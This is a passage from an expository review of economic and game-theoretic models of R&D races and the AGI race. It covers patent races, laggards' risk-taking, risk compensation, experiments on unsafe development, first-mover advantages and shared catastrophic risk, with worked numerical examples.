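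In ε-preemption, named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small number, the firm that starts later leaves the race because it can never overtake the leader in experience. It leaves even though its chance of winning would be almost as good as the leader's.

Both firms may keep racing if the laggard can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when research has two stages, since a firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. It then becomes the leader, and the rival may quit instead.

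Delays in learning about a rival's progress also make leapfrogging possible. In another version of the model, each firm can advance one or two steps per period and learns what its rival did only when the period ends. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one. A firm one step behind can catch up before the leader reacts, but a firm two or more steps behind drops out.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance. If the leader takes only one step, the follower can take two and tie. If the leader takes two, the follower cannot win and should quit, but then the leader has wasted money on the second step. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize, with the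 leader taking two steps 76 percent of the time and the follower quitting 86 percent of the time.

The sooner firms learn of each other's progress, the less time a laggard has to catch up unseen. In the limit, where they learn of it instantly, firms compete only while they are exactly level. Secrecy therefore helps keep laggards in the race.

### Why ties are fiercest

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985 working paper; 1987 journal article) studies how hard firms work when they are ahead, behind or level. It splits Lee and Wilde's single-stage race into two equally difficult stages. Discovery is memoryless within each stage, meaning that past work on the stage does not change a firm's chance of finishing it. Both firms know immediately when either has finished the first stage.

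A firm's effort depends on how much it would gain from its next success, which is the value of the position it would reach minus the value of its present position. A rival's success also affects the firm's effort, because it makes the firm's present position less valuable.

The worked example for the single-stage race can show this. The prize is still 1, the interest rate is 0.1 and a hazard rate of h costs h²/2 per year, but each firm now has to succeed twice. With this cost formula, a firm's best hazard rate equals its gain from the next success. The race has to be solved backwards, starting from the point where both firms have finished the first stage. They are then in the original two-firm race, where each has a hazard rate of 0.70 and an expected profit of 0.30.

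Now suppose only one firm has finished the first stage. Let v be the value of leading, h the leader's hazard rate and k the follower's. Then

0.1v = h(1 − v) − h²/2 − k(v − 0.30).

The left side is a year's interest on the value of leading. On the right are the leader's expected gain from winning, its research cost and its expected loss from letting the follower catch up. Solving this together with a similar equation for the follower, and then solving for the start of the race, gives these values:

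| Firm's position | Value now | Value after its next success | Gain, equal to its hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Ahead | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Behind | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Level with one stage left | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The leader works almost twice as hard as the follower because its next success wins the prize. The follower's next success would only bring it level, with the part of the race that takes the most effort still to come. The follower wins about one time in six. If it catches up, both firms speed up sharply. The former leader has more to gain by finishing because the value of its position has fallen from 0.53 to 0.30, and the former follower is now one success from the prize.

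Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both work hardest when they are level in the second stage. They couldn't prove how each firm's effort would change when one first took the lead. In their simulations, a follower that stayed in the race always slowed down, and the leader usually sped up.

A follower may also quit if it must pay fixed costs to stay in the race. In the example, it quits if keeping its laboratory open costs 0.04 a year, or 4 percent of the prize. The leader then has no rival and settles at a hazard rate of 0.44, below the 0.45 at which both firms would have started.

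Sharing research also has a drawback in the model. The leader could sell its first-stage results to the follower, which would then not have to repeat the work. In the example without laboratory costs, the leader would lose an advantage worth 0.23 and the follower would gain 0.25, so they could agree on a price in between. But the sale would raise the combined hazard rate from 0.72 to 1.39. Sharing discoveries may reduce enmity between AGI teams, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman hoped, but it may also turn a race with a clear leader into a close one, where the pressure to hurry is greatest.

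Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached similar conclusions. Their main model resembles a tug of war, in which a single number shows who is ahead and by how much. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

### Do leaders really try harder?

By contrast, Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the disk-drive industry found that firms behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives. The study covered 1971 to 1988, when manufacturers were competing to fit more data onto each disk. One possible reason for the result is that they weren't racing for a single prize. A leader that brings out a better drive replaces some of its own sales, whereas a laggard mostly takes sales from others. Another generation of drives always followed, so a firm that lost one round still had a reason to invest.

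Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and wide gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so the tie may not have been the reason. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players' average effort was highest when they were tied. The claim that players compete hardest when tied therefore has more support than the claim that leaders try harder than followers.

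### When falling behind is dangerous

Falling behind in a patent race reduces a firm's chance at a future prize, but falling behind in weapons research may put a state in immediate danger, because its rival can use even an early version of a weapon. Vally Koubi's 1999 article on military technology races adapted Grossman and Shapiro's model to this situation. She argued that the laggard raises its effort instead of quitting when falling behind shifts power to its rival.

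This can happen, for example, when two states are trying to build the same weapon. A state that has it alone gains 0.05 a year, and the other loses 0.10 a year until it builds its own. With the same interest rate and cost formula as before, both states start with a hazard rate of 0.27. Once one succeeds, it has nothing more to gain and stops. The other raises its hazard rate to 0.36, because success would now end a continuing loss.

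The laggard speeds up because it loses more by being behind than it would have gained by being ahead. If both amounts were 0.10 a year, the states would start at 0.36 and the laggard would keep the same pace.

Koubi tested her argument on the race between the United States and the Soviet Union to build missiles and anti-missile defences. Neither side gave up when the other moved ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States expanded its missile programme. When the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow in the 1960s, American engineers were developing missiles with several warheads, partly to overwhelm such defences.

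This is limited evidence for the theory. One rivalry between two superpowers can't show what weaker states would do, and because the Soviet Union was secretive, outsiders had to estimate how much research it was doing. The two governments may also have increased their efforts for other reasons, such as pressure from their armed forces and arms manufacturers.

The race to AGI could resemble a patent race or an arms race. A company that expects the winner to take the whole market may quit if it falls too far behind. A state has a reason to speed up if it expects advanced AI to shift military power even before anyone builds AGI.

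### Why a laggard gambles

A laggard may not be able to afford more research, but it can still take more risk. Suppose a leader will finish in two years. A laggard can choose a reliable method that takes three years, or an unreliable one that is equally likely to take one year or five. Both methods take three years on average, but the reliable one is sure to lose and the unreliable one wins half the time. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a model of a two-stage race, likewise predicts that the leader will invest more while the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path.

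In a patent race, the laggard bears most of the loss if this gamble fails. Stafford and colleagues instead consider technologies whose failure would harm both sides. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck, and each can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. Waiting reduces the danger but gives the rival time to win. A state that deploys early can also choose between a cautious version and a more powerful but riskier one.

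The laggard's choice depends on its capability and on enmity. As in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, let winning be worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe success 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose a state has one opportunity to deploy early. Deploying early wins the race with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise leaves the state's position unchanged. If the state waits, it loses the race with probability L but runs no risk of disaster.

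Waiting is worth 1 − Le. Deploying early is worth w + (1 − w − d)(1 − Le). Subtracting one from the other shows that the state should deploy early if

Le(w + d) > d.

The table applies this formula to a laggard at three levels of capability and to a former laggard that has caught up. The one that has caught up can deploy a version as powerful as the capable laggard's at a tenth of the risk, because it understands the technology better.

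| State | Chance of losing if it waits | Chance that early deployment wins | Risk of disaster | Deploys early if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laggard | 90% | 40% | 20% | 0.37 |
| Weak laggard | 90% | 10% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Very weak laggard | 90% | 2% | 20% | Never |
| Former laggard, now level | 50% | 40% | 2% | 0.10 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the capable laggard accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster, but only 2 percent if it catches up, so a close race is safer than one with a desperate but capable laggard. At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard waits and deploys early only after it has caught up, so the close race is more dangerous. This simple calculation leaves out the rival's response, but Stafford and colleagues reach the same two conclusions when both states choose strategically.

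Their results differ from those of Grossman and Shapiro because laggards face different losses. A laggard in a patent race pays for its research even if it loses, so a small chance of winning discourages it. A laggard in a risky technology race may have little to lose by cutting corners if it expects its rival to win and considers that outcome almost as bad as a disaster.

### How safer technology can raise the risk

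Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can reduce the danger less than expected, or even increase it. They attribute this to risk compensation, in which people respond to greater safety by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. Risk compensation matters when states are not yet deploying the riskiest version of a technology.

Suppose the former laggard in the table has an enmity of 0.8. The advantage of deploying early over waiting is Le(w + d) − d, which is 0.148 for the cautious version. A more powerful version would win 60 percent of the time but carry a 20 percent risk of disaster, and its advantage is only 0.120. The state therefore chooses the cautious version, which carries a 2 percent risk of disaster.

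Suppose researchers halve the danger of the powerful version, to 10 percent. Its advantage rises to 0.180, so the state switches to it. The safety improvement has therefore raised the risk of disaster from 2 to 10 percent. The risk would end up lower than before only if researchers reduced the danger of the powerful version to below 2 percent.

More hostile states might have chosen the powerful version anyway. At an enmity of 1, the powerful version's advantage is 0.20 before the improvement and the cautious version's is 0.19. Halving the powerful version's danger then reduces the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Safety research is therefore less likely to backfire when it improves a version that states already use, so this warning is narrower than the claim that safety research encourages racing in general.

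### A race of many steps

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues model an AI race of W steps in which unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones. Developers receive a small benefit each round, and the first to complete all W steps wins a much larger prize. Unsafe developers may suffer a setback that destroys their winnings. The probability of a setback is p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe.

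Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to copy more successful ones, rather than assuming that developers calculate their best strategy. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

When the race is short, the final prize matters much more than the benefits along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings with a probability of only 1 − p. Both therefore do better by being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

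p > 1 − 1/s.

This does not mean that safety will spread. Imagine a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it shares the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, so it expects a quarter of the prize. If it is unsafe, it wins outright against a safe rival and shares with an unsafe one, for an average of three quarters. It also finishes s times as fast, but it may lose everything. Safety is the better choice only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

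p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off than safe development would. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without regulation because the risk is so high. Between the two, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

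In a long race, the prize is far away, so the benefits of each round matter more. In one simulation with a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe developers dominated short races, while safe and copying developers did better in long ones. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how close the finish is. However, the three types of developer follow simple rules. None of them responds to being ahead or behind, and the only one that changes its behaviour does so by copying its rival's last move.

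### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a similar race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, whom they recruited online and paired at random as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who advanced furthest won a prize of 100 experimental currency units.

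A winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, and a player who was unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. Players could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held up. Players were about as likely to act unsafely when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later.

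They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. For a player who was level and had been safe in the last round, the estimates imply that a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development would rise to about 65 percent if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to be unsafe later.

The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the last round, being one step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 43 percent of the time. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just been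 unsafe and the rival safe, being further ahead was instead estimated to make the player slightly more likely to be unsafe.

A player's position in the race is also hard to separate from their character. Players usually fall behind by being safe while a rival is unsafe, so those who are behind tend to be more cautious. The researchers accept that their estimates show associations and can't isolate the effect of one choice on the next.

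The rules may also explain part of the result. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose unsafe development and keep the extra earnings at no risk. That player had a good reason to be unsafe even without fear of falling behind. The weaker teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take more risks for a similar reason.

A player's setback in the experiment did not harm the rival, so the game left out the risk of shared disaster that makes an AGI race unusual. Players who cared about a shared danger might have been more careful, or might have left the caution to their rival. The game also had only two competitors, no regulators and no way for players to make binding agreements. Its participants were members of the public playing for small stakes, and they had far less time than a company or government would have to decide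 how to respond when a rival pulled ahead.

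## The first-mover prize: from a patent to a decisive advantage

A racer decides how fast to go, and how many corners to cut after falling behind, based on what it expects from winning and from losing. A firm in a patent race can estimate both payoffs from the size of the market. Nobody can do that for AGI, and some writers argue that the first to build it could end the competition permanently.

### A patent, a weapon and AGI

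A patent covers one invention, so it is worth at most the profits from using, selling or licensing that invention. It usually expires 20 years after the inventor applies for it. Rivals may find another way to do the same thing long before then, as the makers of drugs similar to captopril did.

A lead in weapons lasts until a rival builds the same weapon or a defence against it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

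Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a highly capable AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. He said this depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far behind the nearest rival is. If the transition takes weeks and the rival is months behind, the leader finishes alone. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A leader that finished alone could use its AI to stop anyone else from building one. A patent doesn't give its owner this power, because rivals can still invent something better.

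The AGI modellers Naudé and Dimitri call the first AGI a "potentially world-dominating technology" and expect the winner to take all the profits. But they also describe AGI as a global public good, which one country can supply and which benefits every country once it exists. These descriptions imply very different outcomes for the losers, and which one is right depends largely on what the winner does with its AGI.

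The length of a lead also affects its value. Suppose a lead brings in 10 a year and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| How long the lead lasts | Value today |
|---|---|
| Four months | 3.3 |
| Four years, like the American atomic monopoly | 33 |
| 20 years, like a patent | 86 |
| Forever | 100 |

A permanent lead is worth only 16 percent more than one that lasts 20 years, but 30 times as much as one that lasts four months. At an interest rate of 2 percent, which might suit a government that plans for later generations, a permanent lead is worth three times as much as a 20-year one.

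### Effort follows the prize spread

In a Tullock contest with m = 1, each of two identical players spends a quarter of the prize. If the winner gets W and the loser L, a player gets L even if it loses, so it competes only for the prize spread. Each player therefore spends

x = (W − L)/4.

Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff, net of effort, is L + (W − L)/4. The table applies these formulas to a winner's prize of 100.

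| Loser gets | Prize spread | Effort of each | Expected payoff | Payoff from quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| −100 | 200 | 50 | −50 | −100 |

In the last row, each player expects to lose 50 but races anyway, because a player that stopped spending would be certain to lose the contest and receive −100. Both would do better if they spent nothing and tossed a coin for the prize, which would give each an expected payoff of zero. But if one spent nothing, the other could be sure of winning with a tiny effort. The expected payoff is negative whenever the loser's loss exceeds a third of the winner's prize, even without any risk of disaster.

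An outsider in an ordinary patent race can always quit and get zero, but a state that fears a rival's AGI may not have that option, because the rival's AGI could cause it a loss whether or not it had raced.

In the formula, fear of losing raises effort as much as hope of winning does. If the winner's prize is 100, adding a loser's penalty of 100 doubles each player's effort from 25 to 50, and so does raising the prize to 200. But each player expects to lose 50 with the penalty and to gain 50 with the larger prize. Heavy spending on AGI is therefore weak evidence that the spenders expect racing to leave them better off.

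Benefits that both players receive, whoever builds AGI, do not affect effort. If AGI brings medical advances worth 100 to each player, the winner's payoff W and the loser's payoff L both rise by 100, and the spread between them stays the same. Such benefits may be a reason to want AGI, but not to insist on building it first. If a worse actor would otherwise build it first, however, L is lower and the spread is wider. Enmity has this effect in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. That may be a good reason for each side to race, but it doesn't show that the race is good for either of them.

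Commercial models of AGI usually give the losers something. In Gan's main scenario, the winning lab gets four times as much as each losing lab, and the labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to research. That share falls to 8 percent if the winner gets only twice as much, and rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, if the winner gets ten times as much. These labs respond more strongly to the size of the prize than Tullock's players do, partly because they are weighing speed against the risk of a shared disaster.

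### When AI speeds up AI research

A head start soon becomes worthless in a memoryless patent race, but it lasts when research accumulates. In AI research, progress could also speed up later progress, because a lab can use each AI to help build the next.

Suppose two labs race through two stages. Each finishes the first stage with a hazard rate of 1 per year. The lab that finishes it first then works on the second stage at s times that rate, while the laggard catches up at a rate of c. If the laggard does catch up, each has an even chance. The leader therefore wins the race with probability

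(s + c/2)/(s + c).

With no speed-up, s and c are both 1 and the leader wins 75 percent of the time. The leader wins 90 percent of the time if its new AI makes it four times as fast, and 95 percent if ten times as fast.

Early success therefore becomes a prize in itself. Suppose the final prize is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Without the speed-up, the lab that finishes the first stage first can expect 75 and its rival 25, a difference of 50. With a fourfold speed-up, they can expect 90 and 10, a difference of 80. If the labs competed for the first stage in a Tullock contest, each would spend 12.5 on it without the speed-up and 20 with it.

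This feedback is smoother in Gan's scenario. The scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Computing power also grows, so a lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish.

Suppose a follower takes the same path one month later. It is behind by about 1 percent of the total distance when it starts, and by 25 percent when the leader finishes. The delay is still one month, but far more progress now happens in a month. Feedback of this kind doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in time. Something else would have to do that, such as the leader using its early profits to buy computing power its rival couldn't afford.

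In Gan's contest, a lab's chance of winning the prize depends on how its arrival date compares with its rivals', but an earlier date helps only moderately. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, up from one third if all three are level. Gan chose this sensitivity to make the labs devote half of their computing power to research, not to estimate how much a real head start is worth. If the gap in capability at the finish decided the contest instead, a one-month lead might matter much more than it does in the model.

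### How rivals catch up

In the two-stage example, imitation raises c. If copying lets the laggard catch up four times as fast, this cancels the leader's fourfold speed-up, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 90 back to 75 percent. A lead becomes harder to reverse only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than it speeds up its rivals' efforts to catch up.

Rivals can copy an AI without seeing how its maker built it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Fast Company Middle East reported that one actor had allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn what made it work so well. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, an article in an industry newsletter, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

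Open publication also spreads discoveries, although a lab can prolong its head start by delaying publication. Departing staff take knowledge with them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Theft can shorten a lead too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb followed its design.

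Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model, released in June 2026, scored just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out seven months earlier, on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A developer with far less computing power could thus stay within months of the leaders. Overtaking them is harder, because copying can at best bring a developer level with them.

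### What second place is worth to a scientist

Models of a winner-take-all race assume that second place is worth nothing. Hill and Stein tested this in *Scooped!* with 1,611 races to publish the structure of a protein. In each race, all the competing teams had finished and deposited their work before a rival's became public, so the losers had done nearly everything that the winners had.

The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. Losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish, but nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer.

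Reputation could matter more than being first. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. An AI company with many customers might similarly survive a rival's earlier launch.

The 822 scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both the penalty for losing a race and the risk of losing. They expected a 59 percent penalty in citations, and they put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. If first place is worth 100, the Tullock formula gives an effort of about 5 for the true penalty and 15 for the expected one, so the mistaken belief nearly triples the effort. AGI developers could make the same mistake, and they have no earlier AGI races to learn from.

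The comparison with scientific races fails if AGI brings a decisive advantage. A team that solves a protein's structure first can't prevent its rival from publishing, and both structures remain useful. The dispute is over whether the winner of an AGI race could stop the loser from finishing, and scientific races provide no evidence on that.

### How long AI leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026 and typically held it for about seven weeks. No lead since GPT-4's has lasted longer than 98 days.

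These figures exaggerate how often one company overtakes another, because a company often replaces its own model in first place. Based on Epoch AI's release dates and scores, OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025, although its top model changed three times. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty in each score spanned more than ten points.

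Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models behind by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14 months. Over the same period, the race between companies looks close, but the United States appears to have led the race between countries throughout.

Another measure of imitation is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This method favors the followers because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier since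 September 2024.

The true lag may be even longer, because developers can tune their models to perform well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

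### Could a later lead become permanent?

GPT-4 led for a year and then lost its lead, which is evidence against the idea that any large lead in AI soon becomes unbeatable. But GPT-4 could do little AI research by itself, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a better model speeds up work on its successor. The index has risen at a steady pace since 2024, with no sign of such feedback yet. However, a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of research. If the problems are getting harder, AI could already be speeding up research without making the index rise faster.

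Leaders have also mostly sold access to their best models, which helps rivals copy them. A model that a lab kept for its own research would be harder to copy. The lab's lead might also not appear in the data, because labs sometimes withhold their most capable models and Epoch AI can score only those with enough public test results.

The same delay could also matter more later. In Gan's scenario, a lab four months behind would have covered only 41 percent of the distance when the leader finished. But unless something stopped it, that lab would finish four months later, so the leader would have four months to turn a better AI into control over its rivals, some of which might have nuclear weapons or attack first. The scenario's 18-month transition is also only one guess. Gan cites forecasts for the same stretch with medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5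 years. A slower transition would give rivals more time to copy the leader.

A lab can have reason to race for a permanent lead even if it thinks one is unlikely. In the example with an income of 10 a year, a four-month lead is worth 3.3. A 5 percent chance that the lead lasts forever raises its expected value to 8.1. Even if a lab expects its rivals to catch up, as they have before, the small chance that they won't could be most of its reason to hurry.

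## A disaster that strikes winners and losers alike

A lab may race for a permanent lead even if it fears that AGI could cause a disaster. Modellers disagree about whether the prospect of a bad enough disaster would stop any race, since the winner would suffer with everyone else. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how much each racer adds to the danger and how its rivals will behave.

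### One race, three games

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50 on average. The probability of a disaster is 10 percent if one developer races and 15 percent if both do. A disaster costs each developer L, whoever caused it. L can exceed 100, so a developer can lose more than it could have won, whereas in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

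A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 100 − 0.1L, and its rival's is −0.1L. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 50 − 0.15L. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Choices | L = 100 | L = 600 | L = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A races, B holds back | 90, −10 | 40, −60 | 0, −100 |
| A holds back, B races | −10, 90 | −60, 40 | −100, 0 |
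| Both race | 35, 35 | −40, −40 | −100, −100 |

When L is 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. When L is 600, it is a stag hunt, because each does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. When L is 1000, holding back is still better if the other holds back, but the two choices are equally good if the other races. Above 1000, holding back is better whatever the other does.

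Racing gains a developer 50 whether or not its rival races, but it also raises the risk of disaster. Against a restrained rival, racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so the expected harm outweighs the gain once the loss from a disaster, L, exceeds 500. Against a racing rival, it adds only 5 points, so L has to exceed 1000 to outweigh the gain.

Between those two values, the developers need to trust each other, but they need less trust as the disaster gets worse. When L is 600, a developer should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. When L is 900, a probability of one-ninth is enough.

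The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If it adds none, even a very large L won't make a developer stop once its rival is racing. If it adds 20 points instead of 5, the game becomes chicken when L is between 250 and 500, and a developer that expects its rival to race should yield. Because the result depends so heavily on these numbers, the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk.

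*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar sequence in a model where two firms choose how quickly to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. When the danger and other stakes are low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind it studies. At intermediate levels, both racing and a slower pace are equilibria, and at high levels only the slower pace is.

### More firms, more speed

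In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that also choose how dangerous their own racing is, by dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms (fragmentation) increases both total speed and the risk that AGI brings disaster when it arrives.

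A simpler example without the delay shows why. Suppose n identical firms each spend a share f of their resources on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total speed. The winner's AGI is safe with probability 0.65(1 − f), so even complete caution leaves some risk. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster.

If one firm raises f by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²f). Winning instead of an equally careful rival doesn't change the risk of disaster, so the firm gains only the expected prize, 65(1 − f). The extra speed also makes its own AGI less safe, which matters only if it wins. That costs it 200 × 0.65ε with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

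(1 − f)/f = 2n/(n − 1).

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected value of AGI to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 48% | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 51% | −2.5 |
| 5 | 29% | 54% | −7 |
| 10 | 31% | 55% | −10 |

With more rivals, a firm can take the prize from more competitors, and its own carelessness is less likely to be the cause of any disaster. With three or more firms, AGI has negative value even for the winner, but no firm gains by quitting. Each of three firms expects a payoff of −35. A firm that quit while the others carried on as before would expect −51, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face the risk of disaster.

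Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Below it, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though the expected value is negative. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda gives the same reason as in the example, that a disaster would affect a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so it may as well try to win.

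The critical size also matters for proposals to restrict computing power. In the working paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work as well as move faster. To use this result, a government would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size.

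Mergers, a cautious public AI project and credible promises to go slowly can also help in some circumstances. A firm that convinces its rivals it will be careful may lead them to slow down too, but such a promise is hard to make credible because each firm would gain by secretly going faster.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a stronger conclusion, that the size of the disaster has no effect on when racers deploy AGI. This contradicts ordinary option theory, the branch of finance that studies when to make irreversible investments. Greater uncertainty is normally a reason to delay, because an investor who waits can learn more and avoid a costly mistake.

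Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it safely and costs 10 to deploy. Deployment now has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each of two states would lose 500 in a disaster. A state with no rival would expect a payoff of 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 if it deployed today. If further research raised the chance of safety to 95 percent, its expected payoff would be 95 − 25 − 10 = 60, so it should wait, as option theory predicts.

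Now suppose the state thinks its rival will deploy today if it doesn't. If the state waits, the rival takes the prize and the state still faces a 20 percent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 100. Deploying first has an expected loss of 30, so the state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

The expected loss from a disaster is 100 in both cases, so it cancels when the state compares them. If π is the chance of safety, I the cost of deployment and D the cost of the disaster to each state, a state prefers deploying first to coming second when the prize exceeds I/π. In the example that is 12.5, whatever the value of D. Deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds

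(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

which is 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 1000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region.

The cancellation depends on the state believing that its rival is about to deploy. If both wait, neither loses anything today, and each may be able to deploy more safely later. A state that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too, since deploying yields −30 and waiting yields at least zero. At a prize of 100 the states are in a stag hunt, where fear of the rival can, but need not, cause early deployment. Tan partly accepts this. He cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, but he says the study describes players before a race begins. In his own model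 the race is already under way, and the rival accelerates by default.

His formulas also leave out the uncertainty that makes waiting valuable in option theory. They compare deploying first with coming second at a single moment, and he leaves it to later work to value the option of waiting. The model therefore shows what a state should do if those are its only two choices, but not that the value of waiting is always small.

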